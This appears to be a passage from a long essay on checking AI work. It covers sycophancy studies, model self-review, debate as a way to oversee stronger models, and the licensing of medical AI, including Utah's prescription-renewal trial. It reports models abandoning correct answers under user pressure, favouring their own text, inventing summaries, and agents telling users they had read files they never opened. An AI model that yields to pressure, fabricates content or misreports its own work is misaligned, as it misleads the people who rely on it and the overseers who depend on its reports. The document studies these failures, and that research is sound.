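### Giving way to the user

Akella and colleagues suspect that sycophancy contributes to the high scores. A sycophantic model goes along with what the user seems to believe or want, regardless of the evidence. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

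*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 102 models from 17 companies, in which users said which way they were leaning on a decision. On average, every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Newer models did not tend to be more sycophantic than older ones, but they were still sycophantic.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in longer conversations. Another model played a user who sent five messages and pushed for a particular answer, for instance by insisting or mentioning seniority. A judge model then checked each whole conversation for unsupported agreement, undeserved praise and similar faults. It found them in 26.2% of Grok 4.6's conversations and 64.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The most common fault was giving up a sound position under pressure without new evidence.

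Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one in which another model had failed, so these percentages do not show how often models give way in everyday use. The judge placed 94% of the failures after the first reply, so a model reviewer's first objection is more reliable than what remains of it after an author has argued back.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the failures from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the models began ignoring good new evidence. Their replies did become colder, and Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 41.8% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%. That matters when the user is in distress, but a hospital that wants to find errors in a report can easily accept it.

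The way an objection is presented also affects whether a model accepts it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested models on pairs of conflicting answers. In one setup, a model gave its answer and a user replied with the other. In the second, the model saw both answers together and chose between them. The models were more likely to adopt the conflicting answer when it came from a user. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to yield, even when its conclusion was wrong, and a casual remark persuaded them more easily than a formal critique. An organisation that wants a model to settle a disagreement should therefore show it both positions together instead of letting one party reply to it.

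### A model reviewing its own answer

The easiest reviewer to get is the model that wrote the answer, but early results were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model whether its answer was right, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown.

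Later studies counted repairs and damage separately. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects on review, and *k* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive only when

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

Review is more likely to lower a model's accuracy when most of its first answers are already right, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts, getting 2,921 right and 349 wrong. On review, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so it gained 122 right answers and lost 159. At those rates, review would have helped only if fewer than about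 87% of its first answers had been right, and 89% were.

Zhang tested 29 openly available models. Self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Stronger instructions to reconsider did not help. On the yes-or-no questions, they led the models to change more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

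#### Room to reason

Some of the early failures may have come from giving models too little space. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of their replies. The limit was in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, and 96 of them make about 70 English words. The results for one model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 exam questions were:

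| Reply limit | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |

The small loss in the first row could be chance, but the gain in the second is too large to be chance. With more space, the model abandoned a few more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones.

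The challenge itself may explain little of the improvement. The models had to give their first answers without any reasoning, so the longer reply was their first chance to work through the question. A model that had reasoned before answering might have improved much less. Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers in which it had been at least 90% confident, so a user who challenges every answer will still lose some correct ones.

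#### Answers that the model can check

Stav and colleagues found that self-review works best when the model can test its answer against definite conditions. They gave five models logic puzzles from the same family as 3-SAT, where finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy. When the models reviewed their answers, they corrected about two-thirds of their errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

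Expert exam questions come with no test that a model can use to check its answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its answers to a set of these questions, it corrected 10.6% of them and changed another 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely changed. The word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, has no single right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. It apparently treated the request for review as a request for a different clue.

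#### Missing one's own mistakes

People may overlook mistakes in their own work because they are proud of it or have invested time in it. Models overlook their own mistakes for at least one different reason. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. The 14 models in the main test, which did not reason before answering, had a 64.5% lower success rate on average when the error appeared to be their own. They had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, because they did so when the user appeared to have made them.

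Tsui traces this to the training examples. Most are correct from beginning to end, so they contain few self-corrections. Examples written by reasoning models contain many more. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, which would be a very simple fix if it worked as well on ordinary mistakes.

Adversarial review probably does not catch what a confident model gets wrong. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model's own errors come from missing knowledge more often than planted errors do, and changing the apparent author does not supply that knowledge. Planted errors are often ones the model would never have made and can easily recognise.

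Self-preference makes the problem worse when a model compares its own work with work by others. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models rate their own text above comparable text from elsewhere. This preference can arise because a model that treats a false claim as true will write it and later mark it as correct, just as judge models accept other models' mistakes when they make the same ones themselves. Hiding the author's name removes only the part of the preference that depends on recognising the author.

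### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. Two models take opposite sides of a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who won. The idea is that a false claim should be harder to defend than to attack, so the judge needs to examine only the final point of disagreement.

If the question were whether checklists reduced deaths in Ontario, one model could quote the lower death rate, and the other could quote the article's conclusion that the reduction was not significant. The judge would only need to compare two sentences instead of reading the whole article. This works if the second model finds the conclusion and the judge knows what "significant" means.

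Waites summarises the theory and an early experiment. Irving and colleagues proved that debate between ideal players could settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In the much simpler experiment, a small image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

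The debaters in that experiment could choose which pixels to show but could not change them. In a debate about a medical report, a model can invent a quotation. The judge therefore needs a mechanical check that quotations match the report before giving the arguments much weight.

#### Is it just voting?

In 2023, Du and colleagues tried a more cooperative form of debate with language models. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After a few rounds, they usually agree, and if they don't, the majority answer is used. Waites reports that accuracy improved by 8% to more than 30%, depending on the task and models.

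Much of the gain from debate between models could come from voting. Three models that each answer once and then revise twice produce nine answers. Comparing their result with one answer from one model credits debate with any improvement that a vote among nine separate answers would also have achieved. A fair comparison would test debate against a vote among the same number of answers.

In Du and colleagues' experiments, groups in which every model began with a wrong answer often ended with the right one, so a vote among the first answers cannot explain all of their results. But the models also had more chances to think, which may account for some of the corrections. Lee's small models corrected up to half of their wrong answers after a challenge that contained no argument. A test of debate therefore also needs a comparison group of models that revise their answers without seeing any others.

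In 2026, Harrasse and colleagues described a later system in which models act as advocates, judge and jurors to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. One version, in which each advocate argued once, reached 85.1% accuracy on a standard test. Another, with several rounds, reached 86.3% and cut costs by 40% by stopping when further argument was not worth the expense. Both did better than earlier systems that used several models, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the arguments and how much from having several jurors.

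#### The judge's weaknesses

*Trust but Verify* (2026) examines a simpler exchange, in which one model answers a question and a second model asks it about the answer. The second model could expose faulty reasoning without knowing the subject, by asking how one step followed from the one before. It had more trouble when the first model was confidently wrong about a fact, because the reasoning had no faulty step. When GPT-5.4-mini asked the questions, it was much better at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones in chemistry than in physics, where it needed to know more to ask a useful question.

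Some questioners raised objections and then accepted any confident reply. Gemini Flash-Lite did this, and its questioning was of little use. The exchange still looks like a rigorous examination to someone who reads only the questions.

More capable debaters may not make the judge's work easier. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a test of whether models' explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five sets of questions, larger and better-trained models were considerably more accurate, but their explanations helped readers no more, and sometimes less, especially when the answer was wrong. A lone reader has to discover what a misleading explanation leaves out, but in a debate an opponent can point it out, provided the opponent knows about it.

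### What to hide from the reviewer

Journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, a practice called blinding, because human reviewers tend to favour prestigious institutions. Blinding would have made little difference to Alharbi's two models. Their scores and detection rates were practically the same whether a paper was attributed to a famous university or an invented obscure one, or left unattributed.

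A model in a debate can treat an answer differently when it knows whose it is. Song cites a 2025 experiment in which Choi and colleagues removed the labels that told models which answers were their own. For one model, a measure of how unequally it treated its own and others' answers fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

Song tested whether a model reviews its own work better when it cannot see how it produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the items under four conditions.

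| What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | Share of its objections that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| The work alone, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The work and its full history | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The work, its history and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a measure that combines the two columns, review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not reliably better than a single review in the old one. An earlier version of the paper reported that it was better than both, but Song later excluded one set of records because they might not have been the model's own output. Using a new session takes almost no extra effort, but its benefit is therefore modest and uncertain. Many of the objections that matched no planted error may also have been sound, since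 a model's work can contain other errors.

#### A writer, a checker and a critic

Waites's document-writing system takes separation further by giving each reviewer different information. One model, the Composer, writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator checks the draft against those sources and, if it finds unsupported claims, sends the draft back with a list of them. Otherwise the draft goes to the Critic, which sees the assignment but not the sources. The Critic judges whether the text is clear, complete and convincing, and scores it out of 100. A draft that scores below about 85 goes back to the Composer with both reviewers' comments.

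The Critic works without the sources because a reader who knows the evidence tends to fill gaps in the argument without noticing. The software enforces this by giving the Critic no function for opening the sources. Waites compares this with the barriers inside banks that stop advisers from passing information to traders. Those barriers depend on employees following the rules.

Across 474 small writing tasks, the Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 (52%) as fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. The system completed 69% of the tasks, at an average cost of 29 cents each. In 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of about 25 points from the first draft to the last.

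One task was impossible because the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research using only the record of a partly failed search, which contained titles, authors and fragments of text. In its first draft, the Composer invented the themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. In the second, it acknowledged the problem but offered nothing in place of the summary. In the third, it listed only what the source contained, and the Critic gave it a score of 28. In the fourth, it refused to invent a summary and proposed four alternatives, and the draft scored 85.

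This case usefully illustrates how two reviewers can each reject a different kind of inadequate output. The Corroborator would not pass an invented summary, and the Critic would not pass a bare list. It is weaker evidence that the separation caused the refusal, because the system was also helping to write Waites's paper on how organisations produce honest behaviour, which gave the models access to the theory their behaviour was supposed to support.

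The totals have the same weakness, because there was no control group. A single model with the same sources and number of attempts might have done as well. Every model came from the Claude 4.5 family, so the reviewers may have shared the Composer's blind spots. A person also supervised the work and corrected errors.

Most importantly, the 52% comes from the Corroborator's own verdicts. Waites argues that the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection shows that the checker could tell drafts apart, but tossing a coin would produce the same split. The rise in the Critic's scores is not independent evidence, since the Composer revised its drafts to raise those scores and stopped when they were high enough. To find out how many verdicts were right, someone would have to compare a sample of them with the sources.

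### Testing the reviewer

An organisation can measure its own reviewer by planting errors, as Schroter and Alharbi did. The result shows how much a clean review is worth. Let *e* be the share of reports that contain a serious error and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never objects to a sound report, then

P(error | no objection) = *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*)

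Suppose that one report in five contains a serious error.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Reports with an error among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 12% | 18% |
| 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

At the detection rates Alharbi measured, a report that passes review is hardly more likely to be sound than one that nobody reviewed. False alarms would shrink that difference further, because they remove sound reports from the group that passes.

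The planted errors should resemble the errors the institution needs to catch. A hospital that worries about misused studies should plant real citations attached to claims they do not support, since a reviewer may be good at spotting altered numbers but poor at spotting misused citations. The hospital should also keep the planted errors out of the reviewer's instructions and training, and remove them before anyone uses the report.

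## What does a passed exam or a licence show about a model?

Credential gating tests people before they start work, unlike planted errors, which test reviewers already on the job. It helps patients and clients who cannot judge the work themselves. A patient usually can't tell whether a prescription is right, but she can find out whether the doctor has a licence.

Language models now do well on medical exams. Whether that should reassure a hospital depends on what a licence requires besides the exam, and on why exam results are informative about people.

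### What a licence combines

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) describes licensing as entry standards for a profession plus continuing surveillance and education. An American doctor finishes medical school, passes national exams and treats patients under supervision for years. After that, she has to keep her knowledge up to date, and a state board can revoke her licence.

The exam tests doctors on many topics on paper, while supervised practice tests them on fewer topics with real patients. Removing a doctor whom both wrongly passed protects future patients, whether or not the doctor ever feared removal. An operator can remove a model in the same way, by switching it off, but the threat of removal works only on someone who cares about keeping the job.

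Removal is a weak check on doctors. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* (Weiss and Richman) describes the committees in which hospital doctors review colleagues' bad outcomes. The members are unpaid, and their decision could end the career of a friend or of someone who sends them patients, so they tend to underreport. Some groups of doctors, however, have used the process to drive out a competitor. A committee examines perhaps a few dozen cases a month, while the software that checks medication orders screens thousands of entries a day.

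### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Doctors' exam scores predict patient deaths. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through about 455,000 hospital stays. About 3.5% of the patients died within seven days. The death rate was 8% lower for patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than for patients of those in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per thousand stays. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training showed no clear link with deaths.

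The effect is modest, and high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways. Still, a written exam predicted deaths when the judgement of people who had watched the doctors work did not.

The evidence that requiring a licence improves quality is mixed. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for licensing dentists. Stricter rules raised prices but did not improve the recruits' teeth. But Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that early American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Perhaps a licence helps most when many practitioners have little training, and making an established licence harder to get adds little, which would explain both results. Bressman compares today's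 medical AI market with American medicine before 1910, when a survey of medical schools exposed how uneven their teaching was. If the comparison is right, a basic standard for models could help a lot.

### Why the same score means less for a model

A medical exam doesn't test most of what a doctor does. It doesn't check whether she will ask a vague patient another question or make up a blood result she forgot to look up. Examiners can leave these things out and treat the score as a sign of the whole education, because people who know enough medicine to pass have usually spent years learning it in classrooms and on wards, and have picked up the other skills there.

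A model can learn the answers without the education a human candidate goes through. Bressman argues that passing a board-style exam is therefore no longer a meaningful benchmark. A model can do very well on test questions and still invent facts, give in to the user or vary unpredictably in real use.

#### Questions the model has seen

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which can include published exam questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. A model's score on a contaminated exam reflects memory as well as ability, and people outside the developer can't easily tell how much each contributed. Students memorise old papers too, but a model may have trained on far more of them than any student has read.

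One way to detect contamination is to write a new test of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), from the company Scale AI, tested models on more than a thousand new problems that matched a public set. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little difference. Contamination can therefore inflate a score, but it doesn't account for the success of strong models.

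#### The same question in another form

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers", which then became correct. The medicine in the questions stayed the same. All six models did worse, with drops ranging from about nine points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3.

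The new version is probably harder for people too, because they have to rule out every other option instead of recognising the right one. But a 38-point drop suggests that some models had relied heavily on recognition. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least. It reasons before it answers, as most leading models now do, so a current model would probably lose less than the older ones did.

#### Uneven abilities

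Skill at one task is also a weaker predictor of skill at another in a model than in a person. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma cites evidence that AI did very well on medical students' exams but failed to write accurate and useful notes from patients' records. Those results are old, but newer models are uneven too. The agents that told users they had read files they never opened had faults that bar exams don't test for.

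### When patients ask the questions

An exam gives the model all the relevant facts in one paragraph, but patients don't know which facts are relevant. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how much this difference matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Doctors wrote ten short scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the conditions that might explain each one and the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups could each consult a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

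| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better on either measure than those without one. Their decisions did not reflect most of the knowledge that the models showed on their own.

In the conversations, many users left out important symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, often alongside wrong ones, and users frequently failed to pick out the relevant one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding in the brain in similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

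All three models are old, and a current one may ask better questions. The participants were acting out an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. Neither limitation makes the exam score a good measure of safety, because the same models had the same knowledge in both rows of the table. A hospital that wants to offer a model to patients therefore has to test it with patients.

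Bean and colleagues also had another model play the patient, which developers might prefer because it is much cheaper. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, far more often than the real participants, so a test that relied on them would have made the models look safer than they were.

### What is easier to test in a model

In other respects a model is much easier to test than a person. An examiner can give it the same case forty times to see whether it makes the same decision, which nobody can do with a surgeon and a real patient. The examiner can also give it thousands of cases overnight and write hundreds of examples of a drug interaction that most doctors will never see. The results apply to every identical copy of the model, whereas a medical board has to examine each doctor separately.

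The number of cases an examiner needs follows from a short calculation. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a model makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that the model gets through *n* of them without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with an error rate of exactly 1% must have no more than a 5% chance of slipping through, so the hospital needs the smallest *n* for which

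0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The answer is 299. For small error rates, dividing 3 by the target rate gives nearly the same number and is easy to do mentally.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the model makes one error in the 299 cases, the hospital would then need 473 cases with no more than one error. Even a model that errs in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors gives such a model a better chance of passing, and because the model is software, the extra cases cost little unless doctors have to grade them.

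The calculation also assumes that graders notice every error. If they catch only half, 299 cases without a detected error rule out a true error rate above 2%, rather than above 1%. If they catch 22%, as Alharbi's better-instructed model reviewers did with planted errors, the limit is about 4.5%.

The cases also have to resemble the work. Forty runs of one case show how consistent the model is on that case, but they don't count as forty cases. A test on 299 ordinary patients can also miss rare problems. If a dangerous combination of drugs occurs in one patient in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that none of the 299 will have it. The remedy is a second test made up entirely of such patients, which is much easier to assemble because the examiner can produce rare cases on demand.

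#### A new version

If the model passes and the developer releases an update a month later, the 299 cases establish nothing firm about the new version. It may be better on average and still make errors that its predecessor did not, since further training changes the whole model. A doctor also changes after her exam, but more slowly.

An exam pass applies to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, settings, tools and access to records. A hospital that changes any of these should repeat the test. A model update is the most obvious change, but reasoning effort also mattered for GPT-5 in Confidence Bench, and a one-sentence reminder mattered for some of the models Lee tested.

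The test is easy to repeat, but it becomes useless if developers get unlimited attempts. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. If a developer submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Licensing bodies have the same problem with people who resit, and the examiner can deal with it by counting every attempt. She should also write new cases, because a developer who has seen the old ones can train the model on them.

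### Utah's trial

The nearest thing to a licence for a model is in Utah, which has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions since January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient picks one of about 190 medicines, for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, answers some questions and pays $4. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and passes difficult requests to a doctor. It may not start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled drugs.

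The trial has three stages that resemble a doctor's training. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months and requires monthly reports that include how often doctors agreed with the AI. The state can end it at any time and for any reason, which is a simpler removal process than any hospital committee has. The agreement also states that the permission is not an endorsement.

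If the doctors found no serious error in the first 250 requests for a group of medicines, the state could rule out a serious error rate above 1.2% for that group. Another 1,000 requests without a serious error would lower the limit to about 0.24%. These numbers are sensible for a trial, provided the reviewers catch the errors and the system doesn't change in the meantime.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company has publicly cited 97%. Agreement rates don't distinguish trivial disagreements from dangerous ones, but about three months into the trial the state reported that no disagreement so far had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state had received no reports of serious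 safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

Later figures, which journalists obtained from the state, cover January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Doctors flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If they had reviewed 600 renewals, the flagged rate would be 2.2%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.4%. With fewer reviews, both figures would be higher. A flagged renewal may not have harmed anyone, and the company reports no adverse events. But harm from an unsuitable blood pressure drug may take longer than a few months to appear.

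#### What the reviewers can't see

Some of the medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it can't, its rules for calling a doctor can't take those results into account. A reviewing physician who works from the same questionnaire can't either, and will agree with the AI because both lack the same information. A high agreement rate would then be the kind of false agreement that separate evidence is supposed to prevent.

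The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which weighs the advantages of requiring access to health records against the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since doctors also renew prescriptions in a hurry. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that some patients struggle to get renewals at all because of cost or a shortage of doctors. But the argument is only useful if someone measures the quality of ordinary renewals. The state could mix a few hundred of them with the AI's and ask doctors with full records to judge them all, without telling the doctors which are which.

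#### Who examines the examiner?

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt the Doctronic trial, which the board's head had learned about from the news. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every case. That was a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the later ones. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing the trial in July.

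Utah has gone further in a second agreement, which lets Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages: a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample. A hundred cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 3%. But the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. These limits make a small test more informative, because fewer errors are possible and the worst of them do less harm.

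A draft law the state published in November would require such agreements for any clinical AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output. Hospitals would also have to record which version of each tool they use and for which patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Without the version number, nobody could tell whether earlier test results still apply.

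### Clear the device, or license the practitioner?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines some medical software as a medical device. This suits a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, because examiners can measure its performance on a fixed task. Bressman argues that it suits generative AI badly, because a single model can interpret a blood test, choose a dose and counsel the patient. As of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative model. For devices it authorises, the agency lets the maker set out changes in advance, along with the tests they must pass. This can work for new versions when the maker can predict what will change.

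Bressman thinks Doctronic's service meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and the company say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the company proposes its own safety protocol and the state approves it, but the evidence comes only after patients have started using the service.

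Bressman would prefer to license models much as states license doctors, with one national set of standards. Examiners would test each model for invented facts, sycophancy and erratic answers before it treated patients, and monitoring would continue afterwards. But developers could all train their models for the same national exam, and hiding the test cases and replacing them regularly would only partly prevent this. A licence for all of medicine would also be far too broad, because a model can be good at some medical tasks and bad at others. A licence for a named task, such as renewing blood pressure drugs for adults with recent test results, would be easier to test for and to revoke.

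Sharma would license the engineers instead. In the first year of the pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19, some within four weeks, and later studies found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested. None was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma blames engineers who did not know how to build better tools or whose employers told them not to. She proposes standard training, a test of competence, binding technical and ethical rules, and tribunals that could end an engineer's career. An engineer who could lose a licence would have a reason to refuse an order to release an unsafe tool.

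This puts the threat of removal back on people, who have reason to fear it, and it would probably have stopped some of the Covid tools, because a competent engineer could have recognised their faults. Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that courts can hold AI engineers to a professional standard while the field has no consensus on good practice. Sharma replies that a field reaches consensus by becoming a profession, and medicine's history gives her some support.

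Her proposal is less suited to language models than to badly built diagnostic tools. She acknowledges that even a system's developers can't say exactly how it reaches its decisions. A skilled and conscientious team can therefore follow every known rule and still produce a model that gives two people with the same symptoms opposite advice. A licensed engineer might insist on testing the model with real patients before release, but being licensed would not enable the engineer to predict the result.

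## Can training replace the fear of being wrong?

Psychologists have found that accountability, such as the threat of losing a licence, improves people's judgement only under certain conditions and can make it worse. Organisations still often treat more accountability as the obvious remedy for careless work.

### When accountability helps people

In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability improves judgement mainly when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. They can't work out what the audience wants to hear, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning first.

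*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) distinguishes three responses to being held accountable. People who don't know what their audience thinks criticise their own thinking in advance. People who do know, and haven't yet committed themselves, take the easier course of moving towards the audience's view. People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it, much as the FBI laboratory did after the Spanish objection.

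Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe experiments in which accountability improved people's calibration and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made them defensive, more willing to put money into failing projects and more easily distracted by uninformative details. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of advertising professionals in which accountability sometimes led them to put more emphasis on what the people they answered to would accept than on what was most accurate.

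What people have to answer for also matters. Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company Heinz paid some managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Judging people by their methods avoids this problem, but following the methods can become a ritual, as it did when nurses completed the surgical checklists before the operation began.

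A sycophantic model resembles the people who move towards their audience's view. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for giving way that psychologists first identified in people. Some people agree to keep the peace, and others agree because they are unsure and assume the other person knows better. Training can likewise make models agreeable, but they also defer more when they have no firm answer, especially to a user who seems to be an expert. Deferring to an expert is often sensible, but a model that defers whenever it is unsure is bad at checking hard cases.

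An operator can hide the audience's views from a model by leaving the user's opinion out of the question. This is harder to do with an employee, who usually knows what the boss thinks. Omitting the opinion removes one cause of agreement with the user, but it may not produce the self-criticism seen in people who don't know their audience's views, because those people have a reputation to protect.

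### Telling a model what is at stake

A person who has been embarrassed by a confident mistake may remember it the next time. A language model usually carries no memory from one conversation to the next. Some products save notes between conversations, and a note about an earlier mistake could help the model avoid repeating it, but the model still has nothing to lose if its next answer is wrong.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue that software agents could still take part in accountability. An agent would report what it had done, answer questions about it and accept a judgement, which might include an order to work differently. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks it must answer for, to avoid penalties. An agent needs good records to report and answer questions, but it will make the extra effort only if it responds to penalties. Several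 studies have tested whether language models do.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn nothing and a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points, up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. On very hard exam questions, the models answered nearly everything whatever the penalty, even though their stated confidence was often far below 99%. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

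Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same in 11 leading models of the time, using questions on school mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% of answers wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right loses an average of 9.1 points per question, while one that never answers scores zero.

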